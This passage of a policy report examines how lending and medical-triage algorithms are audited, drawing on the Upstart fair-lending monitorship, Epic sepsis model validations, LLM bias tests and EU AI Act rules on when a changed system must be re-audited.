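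The new guidance is not enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner who found that a bank had never validated its scorecard would have to connect that failure to something illegal or unsafe. This makes it harder to intervene before borrowers or the bank are harmed.

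The agencies' guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other machine-learning models. If the bank used a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements and fed the summaries into its scorecard, the guidance would cover the scorecard but not the language model. Validators who tested only the scorecard could miss an income figure that the language model had misread.

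Discrimination law still applies to lenders that use language models. The agencies say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on tools outside the guidance. They also planned to issue a public request for information, which would create no duties, about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

Mortgage lenders face some additional pressure from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages. Agarwal and colleagues report that both issued rules, in December 2025 and April 2026, requiring lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

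### Lenders that are not banks

SR 26-2 does not apply to a finance company that lends its own money, but the company must still obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can examine some non-bank lenders, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate others.

Regulators have occasionally imposed stricter requirements on a single company. In 2020, the CFPB required Upstart, an online lending platform, to give notice before making significant changes to its model, test the model periodically for adverse impact, and research less discriminatory versions. These requirements did not apply to Upstart's competitors.

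The guidance can also apply indirectly to a non-bank's model when a bank uses it. The bank should then validate the model and monitor its results, even if the vendor withholds the code. This matters because lenders often buy AI products from vendors. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure that 63 percent of lenders using AI in 2024 relied on third-party products.

### The federal position on unintended discrimination

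Since 1977, the CFPB's Regulation B and its predecessors had recognised disparate impact, or unintended discrimination, in credit through an "effects test". The CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026)).

The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discriminating "on the basis of" race covers acting because of race, not the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* counters that Congress, the courts and regulators had taken the opposite view for 50 years. The FTC also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

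The CFPB's rule leaves the Fair Housing Act unchanged. That law covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. State laws also remain, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. An unintended racial gap in mortgage approvals can therefore still lead to a federal lawsuit, but people harmed by the same gap in personal loans may have to rely on state law.

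Courts could reverse the change. Two advocacy groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed a lawsuit in Washington in May, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor. BLDS helped monitor Upstart, so it may have business at stake. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) announced a second lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts in October. Until the courts decide, an audit requirement for lenders should state its own measure of disparity, as one for employers should.

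### Searching for a less discriminatory scorecard

A disparate-impact analysis has three steps, which the law firm Relman Colfax sets out in its reports on Upstart. Auditors first determine whether the model disadvantages a protected group, and then whether it serves a legitimate business need. If it does both, they examine whether a less discriminatory model could serve that need as well.

How large a lending disparity appears depends partly on whether the analyst compares approvals or denials. In 2023, lenders denied 16.6 percent of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8 percent of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. The impact ratio for approvals is about 0.834 / 0.942, or 0.89, which would pass the traditional 0.8 test even though lenders denied Black applicants nearly three times as often.

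A racial gap in mortgage denials does not prove that lenders discriminated. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that differences in observable risk, such as credit scores, explained most of the gap. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, some of which reflected other risk factors. But a lender can search for a better model without determining whether discrimination occurred, because a legitimate measure of risk may have a substitute that predicts default as well and rejects fewer people from one group.

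Suppose the invented bank compares two scorecards on the same 10,000 applicants:

| | Scorecard 1 | Scorecard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 4,800 of 8,000 (60%) | 4,640 of 8,000 (58%) |
| Group B approved | 840 of 2,000 (42%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Loans made | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Expected defaults | 282 (5%) | 282 (5%) |

Both scorecards approve the strongest applicants but differ on people near the cut-off. Scorecard 2 might count on-time rent payments where Scorecard 1 counts the length of a credit history. In the simplest case, Scorecard 2 approves 160 more people from group B and 160 fewer from group A. If 10 percent of each 160 would default, switching to Scorecard 2 would add 16 defaults from group B and remove 16 from group A. A bank that compared only default rates would have no reason to prefer Scorecard 2, and might never look for it.

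The choice does deny loans to 160 people in group A who would otherwise have received them. Opponents of disparate-impact rules object that choosing a model for its racial effects is itself discrimination, and the Justice Department made a similar argument against Colorado's first AI act. Supporters can answer that neither scorecard uses race and that the bank has no business reason to prefer the one with the larger gap.

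To find alternative models, an analyst has a computer train models with many combinations of variables and training settings, and records each model's accuracy and impact ratios. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) rejected alternatives that performed meaningfully worse, failed ordinary validation or created a substantial new gap for another group.

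The default rates of the alternatives are partly guesswork because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The hypothetical bank could learn some of this by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off.

### A third party inside Upstart

Upstart's model predicts, for banks and investors that fund loans, which borrowers will default or repay early. Its inputs include applicants' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this.

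That December, the two organisations and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to an outside investigation. Under the contract published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), Upstart hired Relman Colfax as a "neutral, independent, third-party monitor". The monitor chose its own tests after consulting the parties. It worked with Upstart's real model and data for more than three years and published four reports.

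*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), by the monitor Relman Colfax, found no evidence that any single variable acted as a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age, but the monitor's method could not rule out stand-ins that the model formed by combining variables. The monitor also found that the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, its threshold for investigating further. Gaps in interest rates were too small to meet its threshold. The monitor had to estimate applicants' race, so the true gaps may differ from the measured ones.

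Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. It began using the 0.90 threshold and improved the tests it runs before every model update. Before the testing started, it had also stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores. But it planned to use its newest method of searching for fairer models only when a ratio fell below 0.80, citing costs. The monitor did not validate that method.

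The monitor also found an alternative that would probably have been acceptable and would have narrowed the gap for Black applicants. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor could only recommend using the same approach on later versions.

### How much accuracy a lender should give up

The parties never agreed on how much less accurate a fairer model may be. The monitor focused on two alternatives, which it compared with Upstart's existing model:

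| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in funders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Monitor's conclusion | Probably acceptable | Not recommended |

Model 4 would have raised the approval ratio of every tested group to at least 0.90. The public reports do not disclose the ratios or explain how Upstart calculates its error score, so outsiders can't judge how large 4.8 points is.

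An invented example shows how the two sides could read the same data differently. Suppose analysts divide past loans into five parts and test both models on each part after training them on the other four. The existing model's error scores are 480, 500, 520, 490 and 510. The fairer model scores exactly 5 points worse on every part.

Upstart's method compares the models part by part, and by that test the fairer one is clearly less accurate. The monitor's method measures the uncertainty in the existing model's average of 500. The standard error is about 7 points, so the fairer model's average of 505 falls within the range that the lender already accepts. On Upstart's real data, the standard error was 10 points, so the monitor accepted Model 2 and rejected Model 4.

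Upstart's method is better for determining which model is more accurate. The monitor is right that a measurable difference can be too small to matter, but its range is a poor test of what matters to a business because it shrinks when analysts test on more parts. The monitor calculated that 15 parts would have given a range of about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2 would barely have passed. A lender with little data would have a wider range and might have to accept a larger loss of accuracy for that reason alone.

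A better standard would be the drop in accuracy that the lender already accepts. The monitor reports that some lenders tolerate up to a 5 percent drop in a common accuracy measure before they rebuild a model, and accept the same drop for a fairer alternative. A lender that tolerates this drop as its model ages can't easily argue that it is too large when an alternative model would approve more Black applicants.

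The profit estimates are also inconclusive, because they are based on the assumption that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, and the monitor found that all three models predicted too many defaults. Another of the monitor's tests suggested that a loss of accuracy might shrink in use. One alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor treated this result cautiously because it had used later data to choose the alternative's variables.

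Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either alternative would have increased its direct revenue, but banks and investors would have borne the losses and might have taken their money elsewhere. Upstart argued that its business depends on giving them the most accurate predictions possible. The monitor acknowledged that a court might agree, but warned that lenders that insist on equal accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, because they chose their existing one for its accuracy. Upstart could decline the recommendation because the monitor had no power to impose it.

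### Testing language models on loan applications

SR 26-2 does not cover language models, but researchers have run paired tests on them for racial bias. In an experiment by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants. A Black applicant would have needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's to close that gap.

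Removing race from the application may not solve the problem, because Bowen and colleagues also found disparities when they signalled race only through applicants' names or cities. In real loan records, Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates, which didn't justify charging Black borrowers more. The researchers don't expect banks to use an unmodified language model to approve mortgages, so their results are a warning about the technology, not an estimate of current discrimination.

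Newer experiments have found similar gaps in some models but not others. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) had five open models set interest rates for simulated applicants whose race was stated. With a short application, three models showed racial gaps of at least 0.131 percentage points, the gap an earlier study had found in lending data. Adding financial details generally reduced the gaps. The model in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* showed no racial gap in its decisions across 1,500 pairs of applications.

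In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, even Mistral-7B, which had almost no gap in its decisions, gave significantly more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood version of an application when it denied both versions. This happened in 12 of 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. A lender would put such reasons in the notice that federal law requires and Colorado accepts. An applicant who receives extra, unfounded reasons may spend months fixing problems that did not affect the decision.

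Two features of that experiment limit how well its results apply to ordinary lending. The sample contained only applications that real lenders had already denied, and the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood, which a lender could leave out. A bank could run the same kind of test on its own system and compare the stated reasons as well as the decisions, but SR 26-2 does not call for this.

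## Auditing medical triage

Medical triage means deciding which patients get care first. Triage software may warn a nurse that a patient is deteriorating, move a scan up a radiologist's queue, or advise someone at home to go to an emergency department. Triage is easier to audit than lending in one respect, because a hospital often finds out what was wrong with a patient whom its software ranked low, while a bank usually doesn't learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Outside auditors with access to hospital records can therefore count many of the cases that the software missed.

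### Which triage software the FDA reviews

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates triage software only if it counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency applies the exclusion. Software falls outside the device rules if it meets all four of these conditions:

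- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors
- it works with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and clinical guidelines
- it supports a clinician's decision without directing it
- it lets the clinician check the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the software.

Urgent triage fails the last condition because FDA assumes that a clinician in a hurry has no time to check. Time pressure also strengthens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. Advice given directly to patients does not qualify for the exclusion.

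| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Alert for possible sepsis or stroke, based on patient records | Device |
| Advice on whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre | Device |
| Prediction of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours | Device |
| Prediction of such events in the longer term, from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
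| Choice between conservative care and a surgeon for chronic back pain | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| The same choice for back pain after an injury | Device |
| Reminder that a patient is due for cancer screening | Not a device, if the clinician can check the basis |

The guidance is not binding. The law firm Covington concluded in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the January revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

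Before selling many medical devices, developers must file a 510(k) notification arguing that the new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In April 2026, FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to let experienced developers skip this step for four types of radiology software, including triage software. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that FDA reviewed several years of successful submissions in one product category and found that it had put every one of them on hold at some point. This was partly because of deficiencies in performance tests or results, even though many of the developers already had an authorised product. FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice errors, since the true diagnosis may be unknown until after a biopsy. It suggested that developers use change plans approved in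 advance, which the next section covers.

The rules for generative AI medical devices are still unsettled. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how to assess, test and monitor these devices. Under the proposed framework, the agency would consider how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

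In the European Union, a developer may assess its own emergency triage system unless the system is also a medical device that needs an outside assessor.

### What hospitals must check themselves

The FDA reviews the product that a developer sells, but no general federal rule requires a hospital to test that product on its own patients. Starting in May 2025, a narrower civil rights rule issued in 2024 required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

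California added two legal protections in September 2026, according to *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). One lets clinicians use their own judgement when software advises them, and the other requires developers to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. As the governor's office summarises them, neither law requires a hospital to measure how well a tool works.

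Many hospitals test their tools voluntarily. In a national survey, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found that 61 percent of hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44 percent had checked them for bias.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors are campaigning for the FDA to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). As with hiring software, the developer is best placed to fix the model, but the hospital has the records that show how it performs.

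### A care score that predicted cost

The best-known outside study of bias in medical software is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019). It examined a score that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing time and follow-up. The study used diagnoses and test results from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital to compare each patient's score with how ill the patient was.

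The hospital used a score to identify patients for extra help, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for this help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The bias arose because the score predicted the cost of a patient's future care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

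The developer could have tested the score against actual costs and found nothing wrong, since it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The score did not use race, so removing race from the inputs would not have helped. An auditor therefore has to ask what a score predicts and whether that matches the hospital's purpose.

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost. This cut the bias by 84 percent, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. That figure comes from recalculating scores on existing records, so it doesn't show how many hospitals later used a corrected version.

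The FDA might never review a similar score today. Such a score does not analyze medical scans or support urgent decisions, so a developer could plausibly argue that it meets the conditions for exclusion.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which makes the record-keeping software that many American hospitals use, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

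*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays.

| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
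| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. About 88 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 had not received timely antibiotics, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. One possible reason for the difference is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor had already suspected an infection. Epic had also tested the model against outcomes that did not come from a clinical definition of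 sepsis.

Some hospitals' results differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with values from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can each train it on data from their own past patients. Organisations have been slow to switch. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to Epic's figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

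### Later tests of the sepsis model

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had trained it on local data. It outperformed the original at every site, but its results varied widely. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each one that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
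|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert level of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. Counting these patients as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60 to about 42 percent, although doctors may have recognised many of these early cases without help.

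The study's definition of sepsis counted only patients for whom clinicians ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. As with the care score, the outcome therefore depends on the care a patient received. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in accuracy by race, sex or age beyond those associated with sepsis rates. But if clinicians overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the missing diagnoses would not appear in that comparison.

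An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by using a silent test. For more than five months, the new version scored patients at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores.

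The number of sepsis cases depended heavily on the definition. Among the same 198,494 encounters, the definition that researchers commonly use gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89, one for public health monitoring gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85, and one based on hospital quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94. An audit rule should therefore specify the definition in advance.

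With the research definition and an alert level of 9, the model caught 82 percent of sepsis cases, but about 37,000 of the roughly 42,000 encounters it would have flagged did not involve sepsis. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, a common step when they suspect sepsis. Part of the model's apparent performance therefore came from patients whose doctors were already investigating.

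### Chatbots that give triage advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a health adviser for the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented in 16 variations, for 960 responses. The American Academy of Family Physicians reports in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that three physicians independently decided how urgently each patient needed care.

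The chatbot recommended care that was too slow in 52 percent of emergency responses and too urgent in 65 percent of non-urgent ones. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but underestimated diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and impending respiratory failure. It was more likely to recommend less urgent care when the description played down the symptoms. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for this effect, which would raise a 10 percent chance of less urgent advice to about 57 percent. The researchers found no significant effect of the patient's race or gender.

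The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so the emergency result depends on a small number of scenarios. The test is good evidence of a fault in the product as it was in early 2026, but it does not establish the error rate among real users.

A chatbot may also give the right answer when tested alone but fail to help its users find it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or a source of their choice. When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the comparison group. The models were older than today's, but the gap shows why an audit of a chatbot should include people using it.

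Software that gives patients medical recommendations meets the FDA's definition of a device, but the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software. It remains unclear how the agency will treat general-purpose chatbots.

### What a randomised trial can establish

None of the sepsis studies described above showed whether the software saved lives. Auditors can count correct and false alerts, but they can't observe what would have happened to the same patients without the software. A randomised trial can estimate this by comparing similar groups of patients treated with and without the software.

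*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Sweden with about 106,000 women who attended breast screening. For half of them, two radiologists read each examination, which is the standard practice. For the other half, AI sorted the examinations into those read by one radiologist and those read by two, and it also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

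The researchers then followed the women to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include cancers that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or roughly 82 and 93 cases. Chance could explain that difference. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was unacceptably worse than standard practice, and found that it was not.

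Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, a statistically significant improvement. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that earlier results showed AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

An auditor with records from only the AI group could have calculated that 80.5 percent of cancers were caught, but not that standard reading would catch 73.8 percent in comparable women. Figures from earlier years would be a poor substitute, because the women, the equipment and the radiologists might have changed. The trial also tested the software together with the radiologists who used it, so its result reflects how they responded to the AI.

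However, trials are slow. This one began in April 2021 and reported its main result in January 2026. Its findings may not apply to a later version of the software or to a clinic with less experienced radiologists, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) notes that prospective trials of AI medical devices remain relatively scarce. Trials are most useful for deciding whether to adopt a type of tool. Audits can then check whether each hospital's current version still works as expected.

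### Local tests and shared laboratories

A tool can produce far more false alarms per correct alert at one hospital than at another, even if its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same at both. Suppose a tool catches 60 percent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 12 percent of other patients. It is used at two hypothetical hospitals, a referral hospital where 70 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis and a community hospital where 20 of every 1,000 do. For every 1,000 patients, the tool produces 42 correct alerts and about 112 false ones at the referral hospital, and 12 correct alerts and about 118 false ones at the community hospital. Nurses at the community hospital must therefore deal with almost ten false alarms for every correct alert, compared with fewer than three at the referral hospital.

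Sensitivity and false-alarm rates differ between hospitals. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins during a hospital stay or when patients have complicated illnesses. Hospitals also differ in how quickly they complete the blood tests the model uses.

Local testing is difficult for small hospitals. If a hospital has 100 sepsis cases a year and its model catches 60 of them, the margin of error on the model's measured sensitivity is about 10 percentage points. For a patient group with 20 cases, the margin is about 21 points, so the test would detect only very unequal treatment. Many small hospitals also have no statistician to run the test.

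Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed a national network of assurance laboratories that would test medical AI on data from many health systems and share the results. The Coalition for Health AI, which promoted the idea, represents nearly 3,000 organisations, including more than 200 health systems, according to *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* (Radiology Business). A laboratory with records of 7,400 sepsis cases, about as many as in the four-system study, could measure sensitivity to within about 1 percentage point. It could also compare results for smaller groups of patients and spare hundreds of hospitals from repeating the tests.

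But a laboratory's average could mislead an individual hospital. In the four-system study, the score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37, and no average of those scores would have been right for both Michigan and Emory. Local training makes this worse because it gives each hospital a slightly different model that the laboratory has never tested. Wong and colleagues could not say how Epic's second version performs without local training, because all four health systems had trained it locally.

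Accreditation is another outside check. An accreditor would examine whether a hospital selects, tests and monitors its AI tools properly. The American College of Radiology suggests that this could add safeguards beyond oversight of the developer or the device. The college already accredits imaging centres and could gain work from this, but accreditation would suit locally trained models better than a single national certificate would.

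The most practical arrangement is for laboratories to test what hospitals have in common and for each hospital to test what is specific to it. A laboratory could check whether the score predicts the right outcome and whether it works for small groups of patients. Each hospital could then run the tool for a few months without showing its scores to staff, choose its own alert level and let an outside auditor recount the results. Small hospitals with similar patients could pool their records.

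A silent test is harder when a hospital already depends on an older tool. The four health systems could not run both versions of Epic's model silently because clinicians relied on the alerts, so they used the new version for alerts and recorded the old version's scores in the background. They could still compare the two versions on the same patients.

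## Deciding when a changed system must be checked again

A new model, prompt or cut-off can make an audit out of date, so an audit law needs re-audit triggers, which are changes or events that require a new check. If the triggers are too sensitive, companies will put off useful repairs to avoid the cost of another audit. If they are too loose, a company can keep relying on a report about a system it no longer uses.

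### Kinds of trigger

The simplest rule is to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, as New York City requires for hiring tools. Companies can budget for these audits, which eventually catch unannounced changes, including a new mix of applicants. But if audits are annual and a harmful change is equally likely on any day, it will affect people for six months on average before the next audit. A company can also have a cautious version audited in January and loosen it in February.

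A rule can list changes, such as a new model or further training, that require a new check as soon as they happen. Regulators can enforce it by comparing version records. The cost depends on how often companies make these changes. If the list included prompt edits, a vendor that edited its prompt every two weeks would need 26 audits a year, which would cost $1.3 million at a hypothetical price of $50,000 each. The vendor might then leave a biased prompt in place to avoid another audit. A company can also avoid a check by changing something that isn't listed, such as the careers page that produced racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

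A trigger based on results requires a new audit when a measure passes a limit, for example when the impact ratio falls by more than 0.05. Harmless edits don't set it off, and it can catch a harmful change whatever its cause, but somebody has to keep collecting and analysing data. It also misses any harm that the chosen measure doesn't capture. If the rule compares each version with the one before it, a company can stay within the limit by making changes in small steps. Five updates that each lower the ratio by 0.04 can take it from 0.98 to 0.78 without a new audit. Comparing each version with the last audited one prevents this.

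An incident can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. Using incidents to trigger a new check costs little until something goes wrong, but someone must be harmed first and then connect the harm to the software, which a rejected applicant can rarely do. *Article 3* of the AI Act includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights in its definition of a serious incident. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore qualify, but a company that never compares the tool's results across groups may not discover it.

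A developer can write a plan that describes future changes and the tests they must pass, and have an outside body approve it. After that, only changes that fall outside the plan or fail its tests need a new review. Routine updates take less work, but the developer and the reviewer have more to do at the start. A developer can weaken the review requirement by describing the permitted changes so broadly that almost anything fits.

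### The European Union's "substantial modification"

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, even if only the current customer will use the modified system. A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

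The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists changing the operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. For systems that keep learning after their release, changes don't require a new check if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, applies the definition to a retailer's hiring tool. If the retailer starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the changes are probably substantial. Four smaller changes are harder to classify: using the tool for all jobs instead of entry-level ones, retraining it on the past year's applications, lowering the cut-off through the vendor's settings, and replacing the underlying language model. Much depends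 on which changes the vendor anticipated in its first assessment.

Vendors therefore have a reason to plan for as many changes as possible. If the invented screener's vendor assessed one model at a cut-off of 70, many later changes would be unplanned. If it wrote that it might use "any comparable model" at any cut-off, it could argue that almost no change was unplanned. A broad plan is reasonable if the vendor has tested the whole range, but no outsider has to read the plan for a hiring tool.

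CERRE recommends publishing examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications, as EU guidance already does for medical software. It would normally exempt routine updates, because developers might otherwise avoid improving their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to its series of papers, and companies like these would benefit from a lenient rule. But the paper also suggests a periodic check of whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, which would constrain them. A new assessment also need not start from scratch, since the EU's general guide to product rules doesn't require manufacturers to repeat tests on unaffected parts.

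The decision is harder when one system feeds another. In a hospital example from the same paper, one program estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first program's developer retrains it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and its accuracy improves. The alarm program now receives scores that mean something different from those its developer tested it with, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither program has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. A re-audit rule for hospitals should therefore also require testing any system that uses the changed output.

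### When an employer becomes the provider

A deployer that changes a system can take over its developer's legal duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* treats a deployer as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would meet the last condition. CERRE considers it less clear whether this applies when recruiters only ask an office chatbot to summarise or compare résumés.

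If the warehouse company substantially modified its screener, it would have to carry out the new conformity assessment. The vendor would no longer be the provider of that version, but it would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the company access for testing. The 2026 amendment spelled out these duties and made breaches punishable by fines.

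This rule puts the duty on the party that made the change, so even an employer that retrains a biased screener to make it fairer may take on all of a provider's duties, while one that leaves it alone does not. Some employers may also become providers without realising it. The Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, which might not know that its test results no longer apply.

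### Screeners sold before the deadline

The exemption for hiring and lending systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 ends if they undergo "significant changes in their designs", which the European Parliament and Council don't define. The definition of a substantial modification is an imperfect guide to what this means, because an older system may have no initial assessment to compare the change with.

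Replacing the language model in an older screener should count as a significant design change, since the model is the part that reads and scores the résumés. A vendor could reply that it designed the screener to work with interchangeable models, so the design has not changed. Changing the cut-off through an existing setting is much less likely to count. In June 2026, the AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which would be more useful if they also settled what counts as a significant design change.

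### The compute test for modified models

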